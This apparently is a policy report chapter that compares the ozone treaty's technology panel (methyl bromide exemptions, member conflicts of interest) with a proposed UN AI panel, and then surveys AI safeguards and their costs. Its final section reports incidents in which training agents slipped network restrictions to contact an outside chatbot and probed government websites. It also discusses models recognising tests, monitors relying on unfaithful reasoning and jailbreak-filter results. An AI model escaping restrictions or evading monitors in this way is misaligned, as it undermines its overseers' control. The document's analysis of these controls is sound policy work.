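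## Methyl bromide: when the options panel had to judge individual requests

Most questions that governments put to the technology panel concern a whole industry, and Canada's plasma torch only had to meet a numerical standard that the Parties had already set. Methyl bromide was harder because the panel's experts had to judge whether each user really needed it. For more than twenty years, governments sent the panel individual requests to keep using the pesticide, even though they had agreed to give it up.

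Methyl bromide is a colourless, poisonous gas. Farmers treat soil with it before planting to kill weeds, fungi, insects and worms. Millers use it to kill insects in flour mills, and exporters fumigate cargo with it. Its ozone depletion potential is about 0.6. The Parties brought it under the treaty in 1992, and later agreed that developed countries would phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015.

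A few large companies made CFCs, and some of them stood to profit from the substitutes. Thousands of growers with different soils, pests and markets used methyl bromide. California's strawberry farmers, who grew 89% of the American crop, relied on it to plant densely in the same fields year after year without losing plants to a soil fungus. In 1997 the Parties agreed to let governments request exemptions from the phase-out for "critical" uses.

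### The two tests and the yearly cycle

Under UNEP's *Decision IX/6*, a use is critical only if going without methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. To count, an alternative must be acceptable for health and the environment and suit the crop and local circumstances. Applicants must also keep use and emissions to a minimum, draw on existing stocks first, and show that they are working on alternatives.

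The nominating government decides for itself whether losing the chemical would disrupt the market. The Parties asked the technology panel to review only the alternatives and the extra conditions.

A government had to file its request by 24 January, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The panel's methyl bromide committee published initial recommendations in May, in time for the mid-year working group. The applicant could then send more information, and the committee issued its final recommendations in the autumn, before the Parties decided at their annual meeting. In the United States the process, starting with growers' applications, took up to three years. In an emergency a government could use up to 20 tonnes without waiting, and the panel would review the case afterwards.

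The lack of a formula for "economically feasible" mattered a great deal here. In 2004 the Parties listed seven figures that applicants could report, such as the loss per hectare and the change in profit margin, but set no threshold for any of them. As an invented example, suppose a strawberry field brings in $50,000 a hectare and costs $45,000 to run. An alternative fumigant costs $500 more and cuts the harvest by 5%. Revenue falls by a seemingly bearable 5%, but profit falls by 60%, from $5,000 to $2,000. An expert could use these figures correctly and call the alternative feasible based on revenue or infeasible based on profit.

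### The requests for 2005

In the first round, in 2003, governments asked for 15,838 tonnes for 2005, of which the United States wanted close to 10,000. The sociologist Brian Gareau, who attended the treaty's meetings as an observer from 2003 to 2006, recounts in *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance* (2008) that the committee at first recommended none of the almost 2,500 tonnes the United States wanted for strawberry fields, and none for field tomatoes. It accepted only 55 tonnes for growing young strawberry plants.

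The committee had good evidence that alternatives existed. The treaty's fund had paid for 232 projects in developing countries, and the completed trials had found an effective alternative for every crop and situation except ginseng root rot and moist fresh dates. Growers could also use less methyl bromide by mixing in more chloropicrin, another fumigant. The American delegation replied that soil and climate vary from place to place, and that California capped how much of the alternatives farmers could use in each township.

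That October the panel introduced a category called "noted" for requests where the committee could not work out why an alternative would fail but accepted the applicant's statement that it would. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004), the category included 47 requests for 10,514 tonnes, about two-thirds of everything governments had asked for. In November the Parties failed to agree on any exemptions and told the panel to sort these requests into "recommended", "not recommended" or "unable to assess". The committee then recommended 44 of the 47 in whole or in part, for 8,511 tonnes.

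The committee's co-chair, Jonathan Banks, explained that when it could not check a claim, it gave the government the "benefit of the doubt", as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004) recorded. "Unable to assess" would have described many of these cases better. The committee also recommended a substantial number of requests because the requesting country's own national or local rules barred growers from using alternatives that were on the market.

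In March 2004 the Parties met in Montreal for the treaty's first extraordinary meeting. The panel was now recommending 13,158 tonnes, or 83% of the first-round requests. The United States wanted exemptions for three years, starting with 9,446 tonnes in 2005. The European Community wanted annual exemptions that shrank each year. There were rumours that the United States might leave the treaty.

The compromise gave 11 countries exemptions for 2005 only. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin put the total at 13,256 tonnes, although the uses in UNEP's annex add up to about 13,436. The Parties limited how much methyl bromide each country could use and set a lower limit on how much it could newly produce or import. For the largest users, the lower limit was 30% of their 1991 level. The United States could use 8,942 tonnes, of which at most 7,659 could be new. The American total included 1,834 tonnes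 for strawberry fields and 2,865 for tomatoes, the two uses the committee had declined to support the year before.

The Parties could add to these amounts later. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the final American exemption for 2005 was 37% of the 1991 level, or about 9,450 tonnes. This was almost exactly what the United States had proposed in Montreal.

The handling of stocks was the weakest part of the process. An environmental group told the meeting that American stockpiles appeared to exceed 40% of the 1991 level, which would have been more than the whole exemption. The Parties' criteria allowed new production only where stocks could not meet the need, "also bearing in mind the developing countries' need", but the American limits required users to take only 1,283 tonnes from stocks. A decade later the committee still did not adjust its recommendations for stocks,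 according to a UNEP report, although little was left by then.

### Advisers treated as judges

At the Montreal meeting, a representative of California's strawberry growers told delegates that the panel's recommended figure for the growers was too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. Banks found the argument strong and, according to UNEP's record, agreed with the request. The European Community objected that this was unfair to countries with no one in the room to plead for more, and asked what procedure the panel was following. Banks then said that he had only repeated the growers' number, not meant to endorse it. He added that due process did not allow the committee to change its recommendations during a meeting.

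The Europeans were treating Banks as a judge, who should not change his mind after hearing only one side in open court, rather than as an engineer, who should revise an estimate after hearing a good argument. His answer suggests that he accepted the role of judge.

The Parties then adopted rules similar to a court's. If the committee rejected any part of a request, it had to describe the request and give its reasons, citing studies where possible. A country could ask the Parties to reconsider an exemption if circumstances changed, for example if a regulator withdrew an alternative. The committee was to judge economic feasibility by the method the applicant submitted, although the Parties hoped applicants would move towards a common one.

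Delegates also disputed technical assumptions. One pointed out that the committee's standard dose had risen from 300 kilograms per hectare to between 350 and 450. Few people would care about this in a general report on fumigants, but when an applicant's allowance is its area multiplied by the dose, moving from 300 to 450 kilograms per hectare on 1,000 hectares adds 150 tonnes. According to UNEP, the Parties later required the committee to submit such "standard presumptions" for their approval and told it not to apply them where a country had shown that its circumstances were different.

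The United States and eight other countries stated that the experts should not apply any standard that the Parties had not endorsed. The panel had asked for guidance on economic feasibility and on how much effort to find alternatives is enough. The Parties set up a group of 24 countries to review how the committee worked, including its conflict-of-interest forms. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's analysts saw a risk that approving the committee's figures so fully might lead governments to move part of the policy debate into the committee, where they could influence the numbers before anyone voted on them.

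### The charge that private claims displaced expertise

Gareau believes that the American case was protectionism presented as an argument about feasibility. China was selling more and more strawberries while using much less methyl bromide, and Californian growers feared the competition. The US government could hardly seek protection from competition under an ozone treaty, so it argued that the alternatives would not work in California.

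He also blames the criteria. When the Parties exempted the last uses of CFCs, they asked whether each one was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, the applicant had to show only that a market would be harmed. DuPuis and Gareau (2008), in *Neoliberal Knowledge*, see this as part of a wider shift away from state experts who use tools such as cost-benefit analysis to weigh the general welfare, and towards the claims of private interests and local voices. They call the attitude behind this shift the "anti-technocratic consensus" and argue that, although its motives are democratic, it may make environmental governance less democratic.

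Their argument fits the criteria well. A request could state a grower's losses in dollars per hectare, but neither test required anyone to weigh those losses against the extra skin cancers, or against the losses of farmers elsewhere who had already switched. It also looks as if the committee's expert judgment gave way when it moved from refusing the strawberry request to supporting most of it, since the general evidence on alternatives had not weakened in the meantime.

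But local claims are not always excuses. Banks himself said that an alternative has to be adapted to the local environment to succeed, and California's township caps were real. Gareau's contrast with CFCs also applies only to the market test, because the CFC rules had nearly the same wording on feasible alternatives. The US government argued in its request that the Parties had recognised significant differences between methyl bromide and the other chemicals when they wrote the criteria. That is a fair reading of the 1997 decision, and it suggests the experts were applying a lenient rule that governments had chosen. An industry can want protection and also be right that its soil is difficult, and the committee often lacked the information to separate the two.

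The exemptions slowed other countries down. In Montreal the Parties again put off setting interim cuts for developing countries, which they should have agreed on in 2003. Several of those countries said they could not ask their farmers to hurry while farmers in richer countries kept using the chemical. An Argentine official told the news agency IPS that it would be hard not to see the outcome as a slowdown.

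### What happened to the requests

The slowdown did not last. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives the American requests and exemptions as shares of the 1991 level:

| Year of use | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 37% |
| 2007 | 29% | 26% |
| 2009 | 19.5% | 16.7% |
| 2011 | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| 2013 | 2.5% | 2.2% |

The exemptions for 2005 to 2013 allowed American growers a total of roughly 41,000 tonnes, about 160% of their 1991 consumption. Well over half of that was for the first three years. For 2017 the United States, Australia and Canada together asked for only 38 tonnes.

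Governments submitted their last critical-use request in 2025, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026). The phase-out, including the cuts made before the exemptions began, has removed about 62,000 tonnes of methyl bromide over 30 years. Gareau wrote in 2008 that the treaty had "almost completely stalled" on the chemicals that remained. He was wrong about the direction of the methyl bromide phase-out, but right that developed countries would miss their 2005 deadline by many years.

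Refusals explain little of the decline, since the United States received about 90% of what it asked for. Requests fell because growers needed less, or because their government decided to ask for less. The yearly cycle may have encouraged this, because applicants had to return every year with a report on their trials of alternatives and, from 2006, a national plan for ending the use. The panel had warned that approving several years at once might discourage growers from switching, and the Parties took that advice in 2004. But chemical companies were also developing new products and regulators were approving them, so nobody can tell how quickly growers would have switched without the yearly review.

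### The uses that needed no request

The Parties never limited the use of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment. Quarantine treatments kill pests that could invade the importing country, while pre-shipment treatments clear ordinary pests from cargo before it leaves port. Countries reported using about 8,000 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, and no government had to show the committee that it lacked an alternative.

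There are good reasons for the quarantine part of this exemption. An invasive beetle can do lasting damage to a country's forests, and importing countries often require fumigation. India requires methyl bromide treatment for logs from Uruguay. TEAP expects many countries to need the gas for some quarantine pests in the long term. For pre-shipment, however, it lists heat, cold, irradiation and several other gases as safer than methyl bromide and at least as effective.

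Whether a use is exempt can also depend on how a country labels it. The United States is the only country that counts soil treatment for nursery plants as quarantine. Others treated it as a controlled use and ended it through the critical-use process. Some countries have made large cuts without being obliged to. New Zealand went from 857 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by using phosphine, stripping bark from logs and capturing the gas after use, though some of the fumigation has moved to India.

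The committee worries that methyl bromide levels in the air have stopped falling. It estimates that quarantine and pre-shipment uses emit 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year, and it has said that these emissions are similar in size to those the critical-use process eliminated. Its advice opens with the usual phrase "Parties may wish to consider", which leaves the decision to governments. But the committee suggests only tighter controls, namely limiting the pre-shipment exemption, preventing emissions and stopping misuse, so its preference is clear.

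### Comparing options and ruling on claims

When the Parties granted the exemptions for 2005, they wrote that feasible alternatives "exist for most uses of methyl bromide", but noted in the next line that these were not always feasible in the circumstances of a particular request. Experts can support the general statement with published trials from many countries. To judge a particular request, they need one grower's soil tests and accounts, which usually come from someone who will lose money if the request is refused. Experts can also leave a general comparison uncertain or give a range, but an applicant needs a number by a deadline.

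Some individual requests are easy to judge. Canada's torch, for example, was judged against a fixed threshold. The methyl bromide committee had no threshold for "feasible", so with each request it had to decide again how much loss a grower should bear. Governments had in effect handed this value judgement to volunteers.

An options panel for AI could meet the same problem. It might compare the cost and effect of outside testing across many developers and publish a range. But if a government asked it to judge one company's claim that such testing would ruin it, the panel would depend on that company's figures, and every rival would object. It would be safer for a regulator to rule on such claims and for the panel to supply general evidence. If governments did want the panel to rule, they would first need to agree how large a loss is too large, and who bears the burden of proof when the panel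 cannot check a claim.

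## Who sits on the technology panel, and how conflicts of interest are handled

In the methyl bromide cases, growers supplied the figures and the panel's experts judged them. On most other questions, the experts come from the industry concerned. Someone who can tell whether a new refrigerant will ruin a compressor has usually made compressors or sold refrigerants, and probably still earns a living that way. Without such people the panel would have to guess at much of what governments ask it, but if it admitted them without conditions, governments would have good reason to doubt its answers.

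### Where the experts work

The technology panel had 21 members in May 2026, according to TEAP's published membership lists. Nine were independent experts or consultants and five worked at universities. Four worked for companies, including Trane Technologies, which makes air conditioners, and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment. The other three came from the US Environmental Protection Agency, a British hospital trust and a Chinese chemical research institute.

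The options committees write most of the reports, and their membership varies a lot. About three-quarters of the foam committee's 19 members work for companies, among them Dow, Huntsman and Kingspan. On the methyl bromide committee, only two of the 15 members list a commercial affiliation, and most are academics or government scientists. Yet Gareau accused this committee of giving way to private claims. Its membership may have been different in 2004, but the growers' interests reached it through the requests it had to judge, and having independent members does little to prevent that.

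Koura sells HFC-152a and Solstice sells HFO-1234ze(E), two new propellants competing to replace the old one in asthma inhalers. Both companies have people on the medical and chemicals committee, as do AstraZeneca, which launched the first inhaler to use Solstice's gas, and Chiesi, which chose Koura's. A supplier that exaggerated the merits of its gas would do so in front of a competitor that knew the chemistry. The committee also includes hospital doctors and a nursing school academic, who do not sell propellants.

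The committee concluded that having both propellants available gives patients more choice. There is a good medical reason for this, since a drug may work best with only one of them. The conclusion also suits both suppliers, and an outsider can't tell how much that influenced the committee.

### Why companies lent their staff

The panel does not pay its experts, so their employers have to donate the experts' time. Parson's history of the treaty explains why many companies were willing to do so in the CFC years. Firms that relied on CFCs had to find substitutes by a fixed date, and their engineers could learn in committees what other firms had tried and what had failed. Firms with substitutes to sell could also meet potential buyers there.

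The sociologists Penelope Canan and Nancy Reichman put more weight on personal ties. *Ozone Connections* (2002), their study of the panel and its network of experts, credits much of the treaty's success to relationships that members built over years of working together. Engineers from competing companies came to trust each other enough to share what they knew. This account fits fairly well with Parson's, because a company might send someone for commercial reasons who then stayed because they enjoyed working with their colleagues.

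The panel's present code of conduct is hard to reconcile with the commercial motive for joining. Members may not knowingly benefit from information that they obtain through the panel and that is "not generally available to the public". Read literally, this forbids an engineer to use an unpublished tip about a failed solvent at their own company, though such tips were one reason employers found membership worthwhile. Information that soon appears in a public report does not raise this problem, and the panel publishes a lot.

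Companies now seem less willing to lend people. TEAP reports that some will no longer pay for travel or allow time off for meetings. Perhaps they have less to gain, since many have already chosen their substitutes and no longer need a committee's help.

### The rules of 2012

Governments have revisited the panel's rules many times, according to the list of decisions accompanying the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/3*. They reviewed the methyl bromide committee's working procedures in late 2004, after the quarrel over that chemical. In 2006 they adopted disclosure guidelines for the whole panel, and in 2011 they considered how it nominates members. The 2012 decision, which UNEP reproduces, combined the terms of reference, a code of conduct and the rules on conflicts of interest in one text.

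Governments nominate the members of the main panel, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years, with no limit on reappointment. The co-chairs of each committee appoint its ordinary members after consulting the official who handles the treaty in the expert's country. About half of the members should come from developing countries, and on the main panel 48% do. This is partly for fairness and partly to bring in knowledge. The foam committee, for example, is looking for people who know small manufacturers in Southern Africa, the Middle East and Latin America.

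Members serve in a personal capacity and accept no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. They cannot represent a country at the treaty's meetings while serving on the panel. The ban on observers helps members stay independent, because an engineer can contradict an employer's position without a colleague from head office listening. However, it also prevents outsiders from checking whether members are independent.

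Every year, panel members must disclose their interests and say who pays for their participation. They must report any significant change within 30 days. These interests include patents, shares, jobs, consultancies and research grants, and for several of these, members must also disclose those of their partner and dependants. Members must also disclose if they advise a government on its policy under the treaty, so the rules treat governments as a possible source of bias too. The panel posts the disclosures online.

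A member can disclose an interest without having a conflict. A conflict is a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs the member's objectivity, or gives somebody an unfair advantage, or appears to do either. A strong opinion is not a conflict. The rules expect members with different views and employers, "balanced so far as possible", and excluding everyone with firm views about refrigerants would leave the panel with few refrigeration engineers.

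Past interests generally don't count as conflicts of interest unless they could still affect the work. Someone who left a chemical company last year can therefore join as an independent expert. That label reflects only the member's current employment, and governments may want to know more.

When a member has a conflict of interest, the remedy is recusal from a defined piece of work. The member might join the discussion but not the decision, or stay out of both, and in either case can still answer colleagues' questions. This lets a committee use what a conflicted expert knows without giving that expert a say in the conclusion.

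The rules are stricter about undisclosed interests. Members can decline to disclose an interest if disclosure would harm national security, a court case, future patents or commercial confidentiality. But they must declare that they are withholding something, and the panel must exclude them completely from discussions and decisions on related topics. For example, a chemist whose employer is secretly developing a new fire-fighting gas must either disclose the project or leave the room when the committee discusses such gases. If the chemist leaves, the committee may lose its best-informed member, but the chemist can't steer its advice towards a product the others don't know about.

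### Fifteen votes out of twenty

Members and co-chairs are supposed to resolve doubts about a conflict of interest by discussing them. They can get confidential advice from a small body made up of the co-chairs of the Parties' working group and the president of the Parties' bureau. If that fails, the head of the Ozone Secretariat can choose a mediator. The body and the mediator only advise, and the experts make the decision.

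The panel needs a three-fourths majority, not counting the member concerned, to recuse a member from a discussion against their will. With 21 members, that means 15 votes out of 20, so six colleagues can block it. Oddly, dismissing a member from the panel altogether takes fewer votes. It requires a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, although the member can appeal to the next Meeting of the Parties.

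Ordinary committee members have less protection. Their committee's co-chairs can recuse them, and the full panel considers the question only on appeal. So the hardest people to remove from a topic are the co-chairs, who sit on the main panel and have the most influence over what a committee writes. A high bar makes it harder for a faction to silence an inconvenient colleague, but it would make more sense for people outside the panel to decide these cases, and the existing advisory body could do so.

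### Who gets to choose

An expert's government has to agree to the nomination, so it can keep out a critic or promote a friend. But if the panel chose its own members, it could become a closed group. The 2012 rules try to limit both dangers by requiring the panel to publish a table of the expertise it has and lacks, so that everyone can see whether a nominee fills a gap.

Governments returned to the panel's membership in decisions in 2016 and 2017, and in 2018 they ordered a review of its composition, balance and workload. In 2019 they asked each other to use a standard nomination form and told the Ozone Secretariat to post the completed forms so that every country could examine the candidates. They also asked the panel to explain every year how it handles nominations, appointments, dismissals and replacements, including how it consults national officials. These requests suggest that some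 governments thought the panel had too much freedom in choosing its members, and that others suspected nominations depended more on nationality than on expertise.

### An interest that rivals share

Competitors are a good check on each other's claims, but not on a claim that benefits them all. The dispute over PFAS, the persistent chemicals that the European Union may restrict, is an example. Chemours, Daikin and Solstice all make fluorinated gases that a broad ban could cover, and all three have staff on the committees. TEAP's *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2025), a presentation to governments, argued that regulators had "improperly extended" the dangers of the two most notorious PFAS to chemicals under the ozone treaty. In 2026 the panel urged governments to align their PFAS rules.

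The technology panel may well be right to advise against a broad ban. The effects panel, which consists mostly of university researchers, looked at trifluoroacetic acid, a persistent substance that some of these gases turn into. It judged the risk to people from the amounts now in surface water to be negligible. This supports part of the technology panel's argument and comes from experts with no commercial interest in the outcome. But the European Chemicals Agency's economics committee recommended a restriction on PFAS in its draft opinion, with exemptions for some uses. A government choosing between these positions would reasonably want to know how many of the people advising against a broad ban work for companies that it would hurt.

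Recusal does not help much in such a case, because so many members share the same interest that recusing them might leave nobody who understands the subject. It helps more to include members with different interests. The refrigeration committee has a member from IGSD, the institute that campaigns for faster cuts. Companies that use chemicals are also valuable members, since they want a solution that works and don't much care who sells it. Electronics manufacturers, not solvent makers, found that they could do without cleaning their circuit boards.

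On the whole, the ozone treaty's governments were right to allow experts with conflicts of interest on the panel. Its early forecasts were too cautious, as one would expect from industry, but they were good enough to justify ending CFC production, and academics alone could hardly have produced them. The case for including such experts is weaker when every company that understands a question would lose from the same answer. The panel's opinion on such a question should carry less weight until a body with a different membership has examined the evidence.

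### Volunteers with less support

The system depends on people who can give it a lot of time. TEAP estimates that members of the main panel can spend up to half their working time on the panel's work. In November 2025 the panel expected to write nine reports in 2026, and by May it expected to write ten. It had about four months to study how much money developing countries need.

Many experts from developed countries have trouble paying for travel, and some governments nominate people without covering their costs. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Ozone Secretariat has helped some of these experts, but the panel could not tell delegates how many needed help. The Secretariat expects its own cash to fall below the required reserve by 2031 if nothing changes.

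This is a problem for independence as well as morale. If companies become choosier about paying to send experts, the ones with the most at stake in a report are the most likely to continue. At an assumed $4,000 a trip, bringing 150 experts to one meeting a year would cost $600,000, which is small given that the panel's estimates inform decisions about hundreds of millions of dollars.

Turnover also strains the committees. The terms of 39 of the refrigeration committee's 42 members end on 31 December 2026. Most may return, since the Parties allow reappointment, but any newcomers will have to learn the rules on disclosure and consensus. Retirements have already left the foam committee short of experts in producing the gases that expand foam.

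### The reorganisation from 2027

In 2023 governments asked the panel to propose options for reorganising itself. The panel consulted its five committees, and none proposed abolishing itself. The methyl bromide committee wanted to keep 15 to 20 members although governments had stopped sending it requests, partly to signal that the chemical still mattered. When the United States raised the issue in Bangkok in July 2026, the panel admitted that asking committees about their own restructuring might have produced biased answers. The disclosure rules cover members' outside interests but not a committee's interest in continuing to exist.

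The panel's main proposal was to give the medical and chemicals committee a fourth co-chair and two formal subcommittees, one for medical uses and aerosols and one for chemicals. This would divide the work while keeping everyone in one committee for questions that affect both areas. Governments had created the committee by merging two others in 2016, when the work on CFC inhalers was nearly over. It now has 39 members, about twice the number in its terms of reference, and plenty of work on new inhaler propellants and unexplained emissions. The refrigeration committee, which is about as large, would also keep two subcommittees.

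Governments postponed a decision in 2025 and reached one in Kigali in November 2026. They agreed to restructure the medical and chemicals committee, in addition to the lighter reporting schedule for foams and methyl bromide, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also made some in-person technical meetings less frequent. That will save money and time, but the panel had warned that consensus depends on mutual trust, which members find hard to build online. If Canan and Reichman are right about what held the network together, meeting less often may do more harm than the savings justify.

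### How the UN AI Panel's rules compare

Members of the UN AI Panel, like the technology panel's experts, serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. The UN General Assembly allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and it excluded anyone who works for the UN.

The technology panel would fail the nationality test because its 21 members, who come from 12 countries, include four Americans, three Britons and three Brazilians. It would pass the affiliation test because no two members have the same employer. But the PFAS case shows that ten members from ten companies can pass this test and still share one interest. The Assembly did not require commercial interests to be balanced against others.

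As written, the Assembly's duty to disclose is stricter than the ozone panels' rules because it makes no allowance for confidential information. The resolution has no provision for AI researchers whose non-disclosure agreements prevent them from fully describing a relevant interest. Under the ozone rules, such a researcher would declare that the disclosure was incomplete and take no part in that topic.

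## What it would take to evaluate AI safeguards and their costs

Even a panel with good members and good rules can fail if it has nothing to measure or compare. The ozone treaty's technology panel had an unusually convenient problem, and its reports were only one of several reasons companies and governments gave up CFCs. An AI panel can expect a similar record only if AI shares at least some of those advantages.

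### Which of the ozone advantages AI shares

The technology panel usually knew what governments wanted. When the Parties asked in 1991 whether industry could stop using CFCs by 1997, engineers could answer by checking each use. Governments have set no comparable target for AI. Guterres wants a framework for managing AI risks within a year, but a framework is not itself a safety level against which to test safeguards. A panel could work from several possible targets, as the IPCC does with warming limits, but it would have to choose them itself.

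Ozone experts could also express progress in one unit, tonnes weighted by ozone-depletion potential, and check it against measurements of the atmosphere. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used to train a model, which laws such as the EU's AI Act use to decide who must comply. But computing power measures the size of a training run, not the danger of the resulting model, much as unweighted tonnes of refrigerant don't measure damage to the ozone layer. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, so two models trained with the same computing power can differ a lot in what they can do.

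AI appears to have fewer major producers to regulate than CFCs did. DuPont, the market leader, made a quarter of the world's CFCs, according to *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from GESDA, a Geneva science diplomacy foundation. The UN AI Panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. But more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it. AI therefore resembles CFCs in its production, but its many users make it more like methyl bromide, for which governments spent two decades on exemptions.

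The makers of CFCs could sell substitutes for them. Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy whom GESDA interviewed, argues that American and European producers were losing ground to newcomers in Mexico, India, China and South Africa, and came to see that a phase-out would favour whoever could switch first. Most AI safeguards add to the cost of a product instead of replacing it, although some customers will pay for a model that misbehaves less, and companies can sell security tools. A leading developer might welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. This would make a treaty easier to reach, but it would give such developers a reason to exaggerate or play down what the rules cost.

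The treaty also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs and paid developing countries to switch. Frank Biermann, a professor of global governance at Utrecht, told GESDA that it is still unclear which worked better. Trade measures on AI would probably have to target chips, because a few countries control critical parts of the chip supply chain, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone can copy across a border. AI has no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund, and such a fund would pay for different things, since most countries have no frontier developer to convert but do lack people who can examine a model.

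Some explanations of the ozone treaty's success have little to do with its design. Matthew Paterson, a political scientist at Manchester, points out that the UN Environment Programme kept the negotiations small and out of the General Assembly, and that the Cold War was ending. By contrast, the General Assembly created the UN AI Panel. Because the ozone treaty had all these advantages at once, nobody can say how much of its success came from the technology panel.

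Trade measures, money and good timing mostly helped governments agree and comply, but the panel's own work needed a target, a unit and substitutes with prices. AI currently has no target or unit. It does have safeguards, the counterpart of substitutes, but few have a published price.

### Six safeguards and the evidence on them

The British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in 2023, listed nine processes for companies that build the most advanced models, including being ready to pause development if safeguards were not in place. A panel evaluating options today would consider many of the same measures, and the evidence on them is very uneven.

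#### Halting training or use

Halting has the most detailed public record because OpenAI did it twice in 2026. In August the company stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central control that cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The timings appear in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*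 (2026), a Japanese news site's summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* and related reports.

The improvement from two and a half hours to 35 seconds is smaller than it looks, because the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and much of the two and a half hours may have been spent deciding whether to give it. Catching one incident also doesn't show how many went unnoticed. Monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that research at Anthropic, a rival company, has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's aims accurately.

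OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no sum. It did say that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, although this varies a lot between tasks. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Part of the cost of monitoring is therefore lost sales.

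#### Testing before release

Tests change what developers do. OpenAI concluded from its own evaluations that its model Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this made Astra the first model to reach the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework, which required stronger safeguards. Nobody can say how many attacks those safeguards have prevented. Tests also become less informative once a model can recognise them.

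Testing can also do harm. The break-in at Hugging Face in July began during an internal cybersecurity evaluation for which OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to see everything they could do. An estimate of the cost of testing that counted only evaluators' salaries and delays would omit this kind of harm.

#### Independent audits

After the July incident, METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research each published their own investigation. Outsiders can evidently do this work when a company gives them access, but they lack a standard to audit against.

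The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on what those methods are. An auditor can therefore check whether a company followed its own procedure, but not whether the procedure is adequate. OpenAI wants companies to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use, as something to work towards.

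The most precise official cost figures are for products such as software that screens job applicants, not for frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or between 5% and 9% of the price in total. Lawmakers added the duties on the most capable general-purpose models later. Applying the same percentage to a frontier model would be guesswork. California has its own frontier AI law, but fiscal analyses of the state's bills mainly cover what the state will spend, not what companies will.

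A good cost estimate would also count only the extra work a law causes. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian rules, but it overlaps in some areas with a framework the company already used. A smaller developer with no existing framework would face the whole cost.

#### Incident reporting

The main burdens of reporting an incident are staff time and embarrassment. Reporting the July incident led OpenAI to cut its frontier training off from the internet and gave the UN AI Panel a real case for its first brief.

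But OpenAI largely decides what outsiders learn about its incidents. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and an internal safety group settles disagreements among staff. In September the evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report. A panel would also have to be careful with totals, since reported incidents may rise only because companies have started reporting them.

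#### Security for model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. Most developers accept the need to protect weights. METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found weight security in 11 company policies and thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine.

It is very hard to get evidence that securing model weights prevents theft. A company whose weights have been stolen may not know, and one that does know has good reason to keep quiet. It is also hard to separate the cost of this safeguard from ordinary security spending, because a developer would guard its most valuable asset even without a safety policy. The safeguard does not address models whose developers publish the weights.

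#### Tools for society to withstand misuse

Governments can also prepare for the other safeguards to fail. OpenAI's policy proposal *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that people who defend computer systems now have a brief advantage, because they can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally good tools. It recommends that governments help defenders do this and require companies to secure the systems they control.

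This kind of measure also works against stolen and open-weight models, and governments can adopt much of it without any developer's help. But the costs fall on thousands of hospitals, utilities and software maintainers, so they are hard to add up. OpenAI has an interest in the proposal because it supplies its own models to vetted defenders. A convincing trial would give the tools to some hospitals and not others, then compare break-ins a year later, much as the researchers in Türkiye did with tutoring software.

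#### What good evidence looks like

Filters on a model's inputs and outputs have better evidence than any of the six measures above, because one test measured their effect, side effect and cost together. In 2025 Anthropic tested filters meant to stop people extracting information about weapons. In a large set of artificial attempts, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters increased the model's refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and raised computing costs by 23.7%. A panel would still want someone other than Anthropic to repeat the test, which measured blocked requests rather than prevented attacks.

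### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering whether to make every frontier developer give outside testers several weeks with each new model. A simple way to weigh cost against effect is:

cost per dollar of harm avoided = cost ÷ (baseline chance of harm × share prevented × size of harm)

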